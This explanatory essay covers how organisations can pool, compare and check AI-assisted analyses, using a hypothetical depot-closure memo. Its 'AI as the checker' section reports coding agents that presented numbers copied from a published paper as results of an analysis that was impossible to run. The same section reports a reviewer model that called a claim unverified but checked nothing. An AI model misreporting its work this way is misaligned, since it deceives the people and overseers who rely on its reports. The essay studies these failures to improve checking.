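In the depot case, suppose the assistant remembers that the finance director usually wants profit figures after each depot has paid a share of head-office costs. When the operations manager asks how much profit the northern depot's customers bring in, the assistant reports £1.4 million. She needs the figure before head-office costs, £2 million, because closing the depot would not reduce those costs. With 10% of the business gone, the memo would put the lost profit at £0.14 million a year instead of £0.2 million, making closure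 look £60,000 a year better than it is. The manager didn't ask for the finance director's definition of profit, so her prompt would not show it, and a colleague who asked the same assistant to check the figure could get the same wrong answer.

### How groups settle on an answer

Even a perfect assistant would depend on what its users told it, and groups often fail to share what their members know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. For every candidate, each member saw four facts that the others also saw and two that nobody else saw. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to combine them to identify the best one.

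Without help, 32.6% of groups agreed unanimously on the best candidate. On average, they mentioned only 1.7 of the six facts about that candidate that were each known to just one member. Decades of research on such tasks have likewise found that groups spend more time on information everyone already has. In the depot thread, everyone can open the accounts and the lease, but the customer's letter and the repair bill are each known to only one person. The experiment did not involve people writing prompts together, so it is an inference that they would neglect the letter in the same way. But the assistant cannot correct the omission if nobody mentions or uploads the letter.

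In other groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as a facilitator. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. It did not know how the candidates had been rated. Groups with a facilitator chose correctly 56.5% of the time, whether it wrote to each member privately or to everyone at once.

This is the closest evidence that a shared assistant can make a group more accurate, although the facilitator wrote no analysis. Part of the gain may have come from easier agreement, because only a unanimous choice counted as correct and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Even when the facilitator addressed the whole group, members revealed only 2.3 of the six private facts. A company could still give an assistant in a shared channel similar instructions, so that it asks the supervisor what is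 missing from the accounts and argues for renewal before anyone approves the memo. It is untested whether the assistant would argue well against a memo it had just drafted.

The order in which people write may matter too. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people before asking what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. This pull towards a number seen earlier is called anchoring, and it occurred even though the number was obviously irrelevant.

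A figure in a professional-looking draft seems at least as likely to have this effect, though that is again an inference. Suppose the sales director, if asked privately, would have estimated that 35% of the depot's business would leave. After reading the draft's 10%, she suggests 15%, and the group regards this as a generous concession. With the repair bill corrected, closing the depot saves £0.1 million a year at 15% but loses £0.3 million a year at 35%. The group has discussed the most important number in the memo and still reached the wrong decision. The word "underperforming" could influence the discussion similarly.

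Rank makes it harder to correct a bad first request. In *CHOIR*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) put a shared assistant into the Slack workspaces of four university research labs for a month. Members tended to ask it questions privately, partly because students worried about how professors and peers would see them. A supervisor who doubts the manager's figures might likewise say nothing in a thread the manager reads. People may also hesitate to change what a colleague has set up. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, every team member could edit every AI agent, but 10 of the 11 edits were to agents the editor had created. The sales director may therefore add a paragraph about customers and leave the manager's original request unchanged.

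When four people prompt an assistant together and put their names to its memo, they have all read the same draft, based on the same files and shared memory, and seen each other's reactions, so their names do not represent four separate checks. If the assistant has misread the accounts, they have all seen the same wrong figure, and their agreement does not make it more likely to be right. The supervisor may have checked only the repair bill, and the sales director only the section on customers. Before relying on the four names, a director would need to ask each person which figures they checked, and against what.

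## Combining answers to separately written prompts

In pooled prompting, the operations manager, the sales director and the depot's supervisor each get their own memo before anybody compares or combines the results, so there is no shared draft. How much the extra memos help depends on whether they contain different errors.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose that *n* memos each estimate the share of the depot's business that would leave, and that each estimate misses the truth by a random amount with variance σ². (The square root of the variance, σ, is the standard deviation, a typical size of error.) Let ρ be the correlation between any two memos' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that both memos always miss by the same amount. The variance of the average combines *n* separate variances and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms:

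variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If five memos each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the variance from 100 to 20 and the standard deviation to about 4.5 points. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6, the variance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.08) = 68 and the standard deviation is 8.2 points, not much better than a single memo. Adding more memos with the same correlation could not bring it below 7.7, however many there were. In general, *n* correlated memos are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so these five are equivalent to about one and a half.

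The formula covers only random error. If every memo is also 10 points too low because nobody attached the largest customer's letter, the average will be 10 points too low, and adding memos will only make the wrong figure look more certain. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) gives a real example. Three AI models marked 608 assignments, and the researchers combined the marks in four ways. The marks from every model and every combination were too low on average, by 1.5 to 3.6 marks.

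Averaging partly cancels opposite biases, but the result depends on who takes part. The three colleagues' estimates of the lost business, 10%, 15% and 35%, average 20%. If the manager's deputy joins in and also gets 10%, the average drops to 17.5%. Whoever picks the participants can therefore bias a pooled estimate without changing anyone's prompt.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that links disagreement to accuracy:

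(error of the average)² = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average.

If the depot would really lose 25% of its business, the three memos have an average squared error of 141.7 and an average squared distance of 116.7 from the pooled figure of 20%. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the pooled figure, which is 5 points off. The pooled figure's squared error is never larger than the memos' average squared error, but it can be larger than that of the best memo. If the true loss were 40%, the pooled figure would be 20 points off, and the board would have done better with the 35% memo alone. The memos disagree equally in both cases, so the board cannot infer from the disagreement how wrong the pooled figure is.

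### Voting on verdicts

A board could instead count recommendations. If five independent memos are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem. The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single memo when each memo is more likely to be wrong than right. If leading questions reduce each memo's chance of being right to 40%, a majority is right only 32% of the time.

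Shared errors also limit how accurate voting can be. Suppose that a faulty accounts file makes all five memos wrong in 20% of decisions, and that in the other 80% each memo is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each memo is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right 79% of the time, and adding more memos could not raise that above 80%.

A method that picks one of several models' answers cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong, so the share of such questions limits its accuracy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit by putting 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models implied only about 2%. For graduate-level science questions asked without multiple-choice options, the share that every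 model got wrong was 12.7%.

### How alike the errors are

Different models' errors seem to be highly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes.

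In Kohli's test of nine models, the majority answer was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were right on 90.9% of items, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a board should not expect exactly these percentages from a budget review.

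Other evidence is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates how alike the models' reasoning was, because forecasters' errors are partly correlated just from being measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who each give an event a 60% chance are both off by 40 points if it occurs, however they arrived at the number.

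Switching to better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Separate agents can also make the same choice without being told to. In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues found that estimates from Claude Code and Codex mostly resembled those of the human teams. But on a combined index of support for social policies, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction, probably because both tended to build the index from similar survey questions.

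### Different prompts or the same prompt again

Pooling answers from different prompts should have to beat running a single prompt repeatedly. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They asked models to judge AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs.

Their pool consisted of 12 calls to a model, using eight distinct prompts. A general grading prompt ran five times. The other seven ran once each and took different approaches, such as checking every step or testing whether each theorem applied. A proof passed if at least eight of the 12 calls accepted it.

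On both models tested, the pool was more accurate and more consistent than the best single prompt repeated 12 times, even though the researchers gave repetition an advantage by choosing its passing threshold after seeing which threshold worked best. When they merged all the instructions into one long prompt, it did about as well as an ordinary prompt. A manager who adds "also consider the customers' point of view" to her own request may therefore gain less than she would from a separate request about customers.

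The prompts complemented each other because they caught different errors. In an earlier stage of the work, the researchers used 12 prompts to look for errors in 140 flawed proofs. The strictest prompt correctly identified the error in 108, and together the 12 found all but three. But some of the prompts also rejected many sound proofs, and the worst rejected 37%. If a board asked several colleagues to find fault with a plan and dropped it at the first objection, it would probably reject many good plans.

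Rewording a prompt is a weaker kind of variety. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score texts such as chatbot replies and summaries, using a prompt and four paraphrases of it. For example, one version asked whether a reply was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, repeating one prompt at a temperature near zero gave 0.89. Agreement fell to 0.24 across the five wordings, although human annotators given the same reworded instructions still reached 0.80.

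On three datasets with human ratings, averaging the five scores raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.42–0.49 for the original prompt to 0.54 or 0.55. Using only answers that more than half of the prompts agreed on produced higher correlations, up to 0.63, but largely because it left out the cases without a majority. When the researchers used the average for those cases, plain averaging did better on two of the three datasets.

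Subasic and colleagues also found that pooling over prompts gave more consistent scores than pooling over models. However, they did not compare either method with repeated runs of one prompt at an ordinary temperature, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging the same text several times. Their result therefore supports varied prompts less strongly than Naik and colleagues' result does.

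### Different prompts or different models

The evidence is mixed on whether to vary the prompt or the model. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had a model write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question. They compared a vote over one model's answers to all three with a vote over three models' answers to a single interpretation. They conclude that varying the interpretation works better, because those votes came closer to the best individual member or beat it by more. The GPT-4 results complicate that conclusion.

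| Question set | GPT-4, plain question | GPT-4, vote over three interpretations | Vote over three GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 80.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% |
| Questions needing several steps (StrategyQA) | 74.9% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 68.5% | 81.8% | 92.8% |

On two of the three sets, asking GPT-4 the original question beat both kinds of vote. On the third, the vote over models did far better than GPT-4's vote over interpretations. All of these models are old, and in the vote over models, two versions of GPT-3.5 could outvote the stronger GPT-4.

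*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports varying the model. The researchers generated several answers with one model and chose the one that models from other developers tended to agree with. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers, this method beat choosing DeepSeek's most frequent answer by 3.3 to 20 percentage points on four of seven benchmarks. The other three showed no clear difference, mostly because the questions were too easy for either method to improve much.

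Part of the conflict is probably due to the quality of the models being combined, since a weak model adds mistakes as well as variety. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated answers from one model when their quality was similar, but that on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the single best one.

Forecasting research shows how much a combined forecast can gain from including a model that differs from the others. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions from a 2025 tournament. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either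 GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

These results need some caution because the researchers chose the best combination and scored it on the same questions, which makes it look better than it is. They also allowed no more than three forecasts from any model, so they never tested a combination of five forecasts from the best model.

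In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested combinations of forecasts on questions that were not used to choose them. He collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 questions and based the main comparison on the 94 whose outcomes became known after all the models' training had ended. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, while a weighted combination, with weights learned from 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241.

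The weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on how accurate it was. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them pulled the combined forecast down. But the learned combination scored only slightly better on this measure than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and the plain average scored worse than that. A board also has no record of 160 similar decisions from which to learn how much weight to give each colleague's memo.

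### Merging several answers into one

One shortcut is to give all the memos to a model and ask it to combine them. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) tested what a model gains from seeing other answers before it writes its own. The same model answered 200 questions after seeing no other answers, one answer, three copies of one answer, and three separately generated answers. Kim repeated the test with answers from a weaker and a stronger group of models.

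| What the combining model saw | Weaker candidates | Stronger candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Three copies of one candidate | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three separate candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The model did worse with three weak candidate answers than with none. Strong candidates raised accuracy by 15.5 points, but a single strong candidate raised it by 8.8, so more than half of the apparent benefit of combining answers came from seeing one good answer. The estimated value of variety also depends on the comparison. With the weaker candidates, the model did better with three separate answers than with three copies of one, but worse than with a single answer.

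In another of Kim's tests, the answers depended on supporting documents. A model given only the candidate answers was right 47.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for one given the documents. Adding the candidate answers to the documents made almost no difference. A model that merges three depot memos should therefore also be given the lease, the accounts and the customer's letter, since each memo leaves out much of what its files contain.

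Merging also works badly when every answer is wrong. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) found that a model shown only wrong answers reached the right one 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when it solved the problem from scratch. When at least two answers were right, counting votes scored 96.0% and merging scored 88.7%, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Prompts written by real colleagues

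Researchers or models wrote nearly all the prompts in these experiments. No published study appears to have pooled prompts from colleagues with different knowledge and interests and then measured the errors in the combined report.

The closest evidence comes from *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025). The researchers asked 15 people with research experience in search technology to write prompts asking a model to judge whether a passage answered a query. Twelve people wrote usable prompts, which the researchers compared with 12 sets written by AI models.

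When GPT-4o made yes-or-no judgements, its agreement with official human labels averaged 0.27 with the people's prompts and 0.43 with the models' prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The people's prompts also varied far more in quality, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 compared with 0.05. Combining answers from such varied prompts could help if the errors cancel, but several poor prompts could also make the average worse. Arabzadeh and Clarke compared the results without combining them, so their study did not test which would happen. Their participants also shared a profession and a clearly defined task, unlike a sales director and a depot supervisor.

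Colleagues who use the same assistant may still think differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to data science competitions since 2019, and found that common AI tools appeared to make the code more uniform without necessarily narrowing the strategies behind it. This may not hold in offices, where people are often not rewarded for standing out as competition entrants are. The evidence is less encouraging for creative ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found less variety in the output of each of three model families than in any of the human groups, and argues that spreading users across providers does not restore the lost variety.

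In the depot case, the strongest reason to involve colleagues is that they know different facts, and none of these experiments tested that. Averaging is a poor way to use such facts. If only the supervisor's memo allows for the £0.1 million repair bill, the average of the three memos will include only a third of it.

| Memo | Business lost | Annual saving as written | Annual saving with the repair bill corrected |
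|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | 10% | £0.3 million | £0.2 million |
| Supervisor | 15% | £0.1 million | £0.1 million |
| Sales director | 35% | −£0.2 million | −£0.3 million |
| Average | 20% | £0.07 million | £0 |

Two of the three memos show a saving, so a vote would probably favour closure, and so might the average of the memos as written. But the repair bill is a fact that every calculation should include. Once they all include it, the average saving disappears and the company would never recover the £0.9 million cost of closing.

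### Using disagreement

Pooling can also show whether a conclusion depends on how the question was asked. If reasonable people ask about the same decision in different ways and get different verdicts, then it does, and a board that had seen only one memo would not have known. This use does not rely on errors cancelling, and it suits a decision like the depot's because it needs no correct answer to compare with.

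Someone has to rule out ordinary variation between runs before attributing a difference in answers to the prompts. For example, three runs of the manager's prompt might put the lost business at 8%, 10% and 12%, while three runs of the sales director's put it at 31%, 35% and 39%. The gap between the two prompts would then be much larger than the variation within either. If each prompt instead produced figures scattered from 10% to 35%, the model would have no firm basis for the number with either prompt.

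Swapping the files can then show whether the prompts or the files caused the difference. Somebody runs the manager's prompt with the sales director's files, and the sales director's prompt with the manager's files. If the same files still produce the high estimates, the customer's letter is probably responsible, and the manager's memo was missing something important. If the same prompt still produces them, the board should ask what each person assumed when writing their prompt.

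Agreement between answers is limited evidence that they are correct. Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In one set of science results, the model gave largely consistent answers in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

Comparing the numbers behind each recommendation is safer than counting recommendations, because when Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code for supporting results, its verdicts changed far more than its estimates did. The comparison also shows the board where the memos differ.

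### A procedure for the depot decision

A company could apply these steps to the depot without specialist software. No study has tested this exact procedure, but each step addresses a weakness found in the experiments or in the example.

1. **Agree what to compare.** The company secretary, who has no stake in the outcome, lists the figures every memo must include: the running costs saved, the extra cost of deliveries, the share of business lost, the cost of closing and the annual saving. Each memo must also cost at least one alternative to closing.
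2. **Choose people who know different things.** The operations manager, the sales director and the supervisor take part. Three managers from head office would probably share the same gaps.
3. **Collect their own estimates first.** Each person writes down a figure for the lost business before using the assistant. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found that models' errors were much more alike than people's, so these guesses may contain information that the memos lack.
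4. **Keep the requests separate.** Each person writes a prompt and selects files without seeing anyone else's. The secretary runs each prompt three times in a fresh conversation, with the assistant's memory switched off, and keeps all nine memos. If the company has a second provider's model, the secretary repeats the exercise there.
5. **Put the figures side by side.** The secretary compares the spread within each person's three memos with the spread between people, and marks every figure that appears in only one person's memos.
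6. **Share the facts and run the prompts again.** Everyone's files, including the customer's letter and the repair bill, now go with all three prompts. If the estimates move together, missing information caused much of the disagreement. If they stay apart, the secretary looks for the assumption that separates them.
7. **Give the board the range and the tipping point.** With the repair bill corrected, closing saves money only if the depot loses less than 20% of its business. The board sees every estimate of that share, including the three guesses from step 3, and does not receive a single blended memo.

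## Checks that do not rest on the prompt

Pooling can miss a mistake that every memo shares, such as a wrong figure in last year's accounts. The company can also check a report against something outside it, such as the sources, the data or the work of someone with no stake in the answer. These checks work even if nobody kept the prompt.

### Tracing claims to their sources

A reader traces a claim by opening the cited source and checking whether it supports the claim. This catches many more errors than confirming that the source exists. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web, then examined the citations. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them, depending on the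 model.

An AI judge did the scoring and failed any claim it was uncertain about, so the true shares may be higher. Other tests use different questions and definitions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. It also cites a later test, drawn from real requests to the search service Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Newer models may do better, but a reader would be unwise to assume that a citation supports its sentence.

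More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so the longer reports would have looked just as well sourced.

Errors tend to enter when a model combines sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three research systems in which several AI agents pass material to one another. In one system, under 1% of sentences summarising a single document had a fault, such as an unsupported statement or a missing citation. In another, Nvidia's AI-Q, 62% of sentences summarising all the documents from a search had a fault. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of that report's errors. A reader with little time should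 therefore start with sentences that draw on several sources. In the depot memo, that means the annual saving before the rent.

Few readers check the sources that AI-generated answers cite. In browsing data analysed in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview. Participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) checked citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them. Even when Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, the highest click rate on references was about 12% (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026). Directors with £0.9 million at stake have more reason to check, but a list of references doesn't show that anyone has done so.

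Checking a claim can take less than a minute. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people took 46 seconds to check an answer against a short article, 33 seconds with three relevant passages from it, and 25 seconds with an AI explanation. By design, 70% of the answers were correct. People accepted 72% of answers with the whole article, 65% with the passages and 87% with the explanation. The passages therefore cut checking time by more than a quarter without leading people to accept too many answers.

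### Passages that reproduce the answer

A passage helps only if the answer really depends on it. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test of this. They call the part of a text that an answer came from its provenance. To test a passage, they give the model that passage alone and repeat the question. The provenance is verifiable if

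L(P, Q) means the same as L(T, Q),

where T is the full text, P is the passage, Q is the question and L is the model's answer. It is also minimal if removing any one sentence would change the answer.

One of their examples is a project that collects police records on the use of force. A journalist wants the name of the officer involved from a 35-page file, and the project has more than 3,500 such cases. A reliable passage lets the journalist check the name in moments instead of reading the file.

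Lin and colleagues asked three models to identify the sentences that supported their answers. The selected sentences reproduced the answer 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The researchers say roughly half of the provenance was not verifiable, although the average failure rate across these figures is a little over a third. All three models are old, but a reader still can't tell by looking which quoted passages the answer depends on. The researchers' own tool searches for a short passage that reproduces the answer, which costs about as much as asking the original question again.

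An answer can pass the test and still be wrong. A model that misreads a clause in the lease will probably misread it again when it sees the clause alone, and an amendment ten pages later may contradict the clause. For the depot memo's 10%, a cruder version of the test would help, which is to ask for the same estimate with no files attached. If the model still answered about 10%, the number probably did not come from the company's files.

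### Rerunning the code and recomputing the figures

Rerunning the code on the same data catches figures that the code never produced, such as a total that someone mistyped while editing. It cannot catch a fault in the code, such as the one that left out 184 eyes in the Moorfields study.

AI agents can now do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 published papers. In each task, an agent receives a paper's data and code and has to reproduce particular results. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers. Codex often stopped because the code needed missing software or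 pointed to a folder on the original author's computer.

Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, the researchers kept only results that were the same all three times they ran the code themselves. A company's files are likely to be less orderly, so an agent would probably do worse on them.

Recomputing means working out the key figures again from their inputs, without the model's code. A director can do this for the depot memo with a calculator. £1.1 million less £0.6 million less £0.2 million is £0.3 million, and £0.9 million divided by £0.3 million is three years. This catches arithmetic slips and verdicts that don't match the numbers. A simple rule can be more dependable than a model for this. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor sometimes missed verdicts that were the opposite of what the estimate showed, and comparing plus and minus signs corrected those misses.

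Recomputing shows which inputs matter, though it can't detect a wrong one. A director could learn in a few minutes, without opening any files, that the depot memo's conclusion depends on the 10%.

### A second analysis by someone with no stake

A second analyst starts from the same question and data and makes their own choices about how to handle both. This can expose a questionable choice that rerunning the code would only repeat. It also takes more work than any other check, although AI is reducing that work.

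Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the code or the results. The agents' estimates had the same sign as the published ones in 78% to 91% of cases, depending on the system. Always guessing a positive effect would have matched in 68%. More than 80% of the best system's estimates fell within the published margin of error. Each paper took 8 to 35 minutes on average and cost about $1 to $8 on the systems for which costs were reported.

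The largest share of the mismatches came from papers that described their methods too vaguely. One paper did not explain which number in the data stood for the Democratic Party, so agents made different guesses. A mismatch identifies a choice that somebody should explain, but it does not show which analysis is wrong.

Kohler and colleagues hid the published results because, in early versions of the system, agents that could see them often copied them. A human analyst who has read the depot memo might also be drawn towards its 10%. The second analyst should therefore get a neutral question and the files, and see the memo only after finishing. Even then, the analyst will miss anything the files leave out, unless somebody suggests asking the sales team.

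### AI as the checker

SocSci-Repro-Bench also shows how an AI checker can fail when it knows the expected answer. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. When they had only the study's files, both agents did so every time.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues then also gave the agents the published paper. Accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex. In another test, they also told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones, and accuracy on these tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. The agents took numbers from the paper and presented them as the results of an analysis that was impossible to run.

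The two agents seem to have gone wrong for different reasons. Seeing the paper was enough to mislead Claude Code, and the instruction made it no worse. Codex went wrong mainly because of the instruction. The percentages for these effects are rough, since they come from ten tasks run three times each. Across all 221 tasks, the instruction raised Codex's accuracy from 62.1% to 74.1%, because Codex gave up less often. A company that looked only at the overall score would have adopted the instruction as an improvement.

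The wording of a request to check matters as much as the wording of the original prompt. "Confirm that closing the depot saves £0.3 million a year" gives the model a figure to aim for. "Work out the annual saving from these files, and list anything you need that is missing" avoids this and lets the model report that it cannot calculate the saving.

AI checkers are weakest on omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made the seven errors they all missed by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. The depot memo's most serious fault is also an omission, since it leaves out what the largest customer wants.

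Litvak did not count false alarms. Because a person has to follow up each warning, false alarms could use up much of the time an AI checker saves. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers caught almost every planted flaw in statistical code but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct programs. The same paper cites evidence that AI auditors find far more problems when they have the logs and code as well as the finished paper, so a company should give its checker the transcript.

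An AI reviewer can also check less carefully when the work has a good reputation. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short business briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, any of which it could look up. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

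Warning the model to treat the 3% claim as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the claim unverified but checked nothing. The prompt also gave the cost of each lookup and of each missed error, so the model was partly acting on those costs. But whenever it looked up a line that exposed a mistake, it corrected the mistake. Telling the model to check every figure should therefore work better than telling it to be sceptical.

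### What logs and signed records prove

A log records what an assistant did and when, and a digital signature makes later changes to the log detectable. To sign the log, software computes a short code from it, which would change if anyone altered a character, and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact version of the log.

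If the company's assistant signed its transcripts, the directors could check which run produced the depot memo, when it ran and which files it used. The manager's edited version would not match the signed text, so the directors would know to compare the two. A timestamp could also show that she had settled on her prompt before seeing any answers, as researchers do when they commit to using a future model.

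However, as Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*, a valid signature does not prove that the recorded history is true or complete. The 10% would be just as unsupported in a signed transcript, and the manager's other two runs would still be missing from it. If the assistant numbered every run in sequence, the board could at least see that she had submitted number one of three.

Without a record, a reader can only guess from the prose whether AI wrote a text. Schnell imagines a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only 16% of the essays it flags will be. Even a perfect detector would do little to help the board decide whether to close the depot.

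### Sign-off by a named person

A named person answers for the report but may not have checked much of it. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 peer reviewers, and 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students with reviewing experience listed the claims in research papers and recorded the status of each, marking 53.6% as unverified. An ordinary sign-off covers the whole document, so it would not have shown how many claims were unverified.

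Schnell's article includes a more useful kind of statement. He lists what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro contributed, including parts of early drafts, explains what he checked and rewrote, and accepts full responsibility for the result. One person can answer for a report even when several people and tools contributed to it. The operations manager could write, "I checked the rent against the lease and the delivery costs with the transport team. Nobody has checked the 10%." This would take her a few minutes and restore the warning she had cut.

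### How much checking is worth doing

Checking takes a substantial share of the time that AI saves. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished version. Even if the model worked instantly and made no mistakes, an expert who reviewed every output would be only about 3.7 times faster.

Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should spend. Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability *q* and that finding an error takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it takes *R* minutes, while an error that gets through costs *c* minutes later. If the chance of still having missed the error after *V* minutes is e^(−V/κ), the expected total time is

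V + qR(1 − e^(−V/κ)) + qc e^(−V/κ).

This is lowest when

V = κ ln[q(c − R)/κ],

provided the result is positive. Otherwise checking isn't worth the time.

With κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on drafts that are wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute on drafts that are wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. In this model, a more accurate AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. Making drafts quicker to check does reduce the errors that get through, so it helps to ask for page numbers and exact passages.

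By the same calculation, a company would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. A board that closes a depot every few years will never have that many comparable memos, and a bad closure costs far more than ten hours of work.

### Checking the depot memo

The times in this table are invented, but two studies give a rough idea of the scale. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checking an article full of data each took about 24 minutes to reach six verdicts, and they classed 11% of the claims as unverifiable. In *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026), scientists averaged between 3 and 13 minutes per document to check and correct data that AI had extracted.

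| Check | Invented time | What it would probably find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the saving and payback | 10 minutes | The arithmetic is right, but the saving disappears if 25% of the business leaves | Any wrong input |
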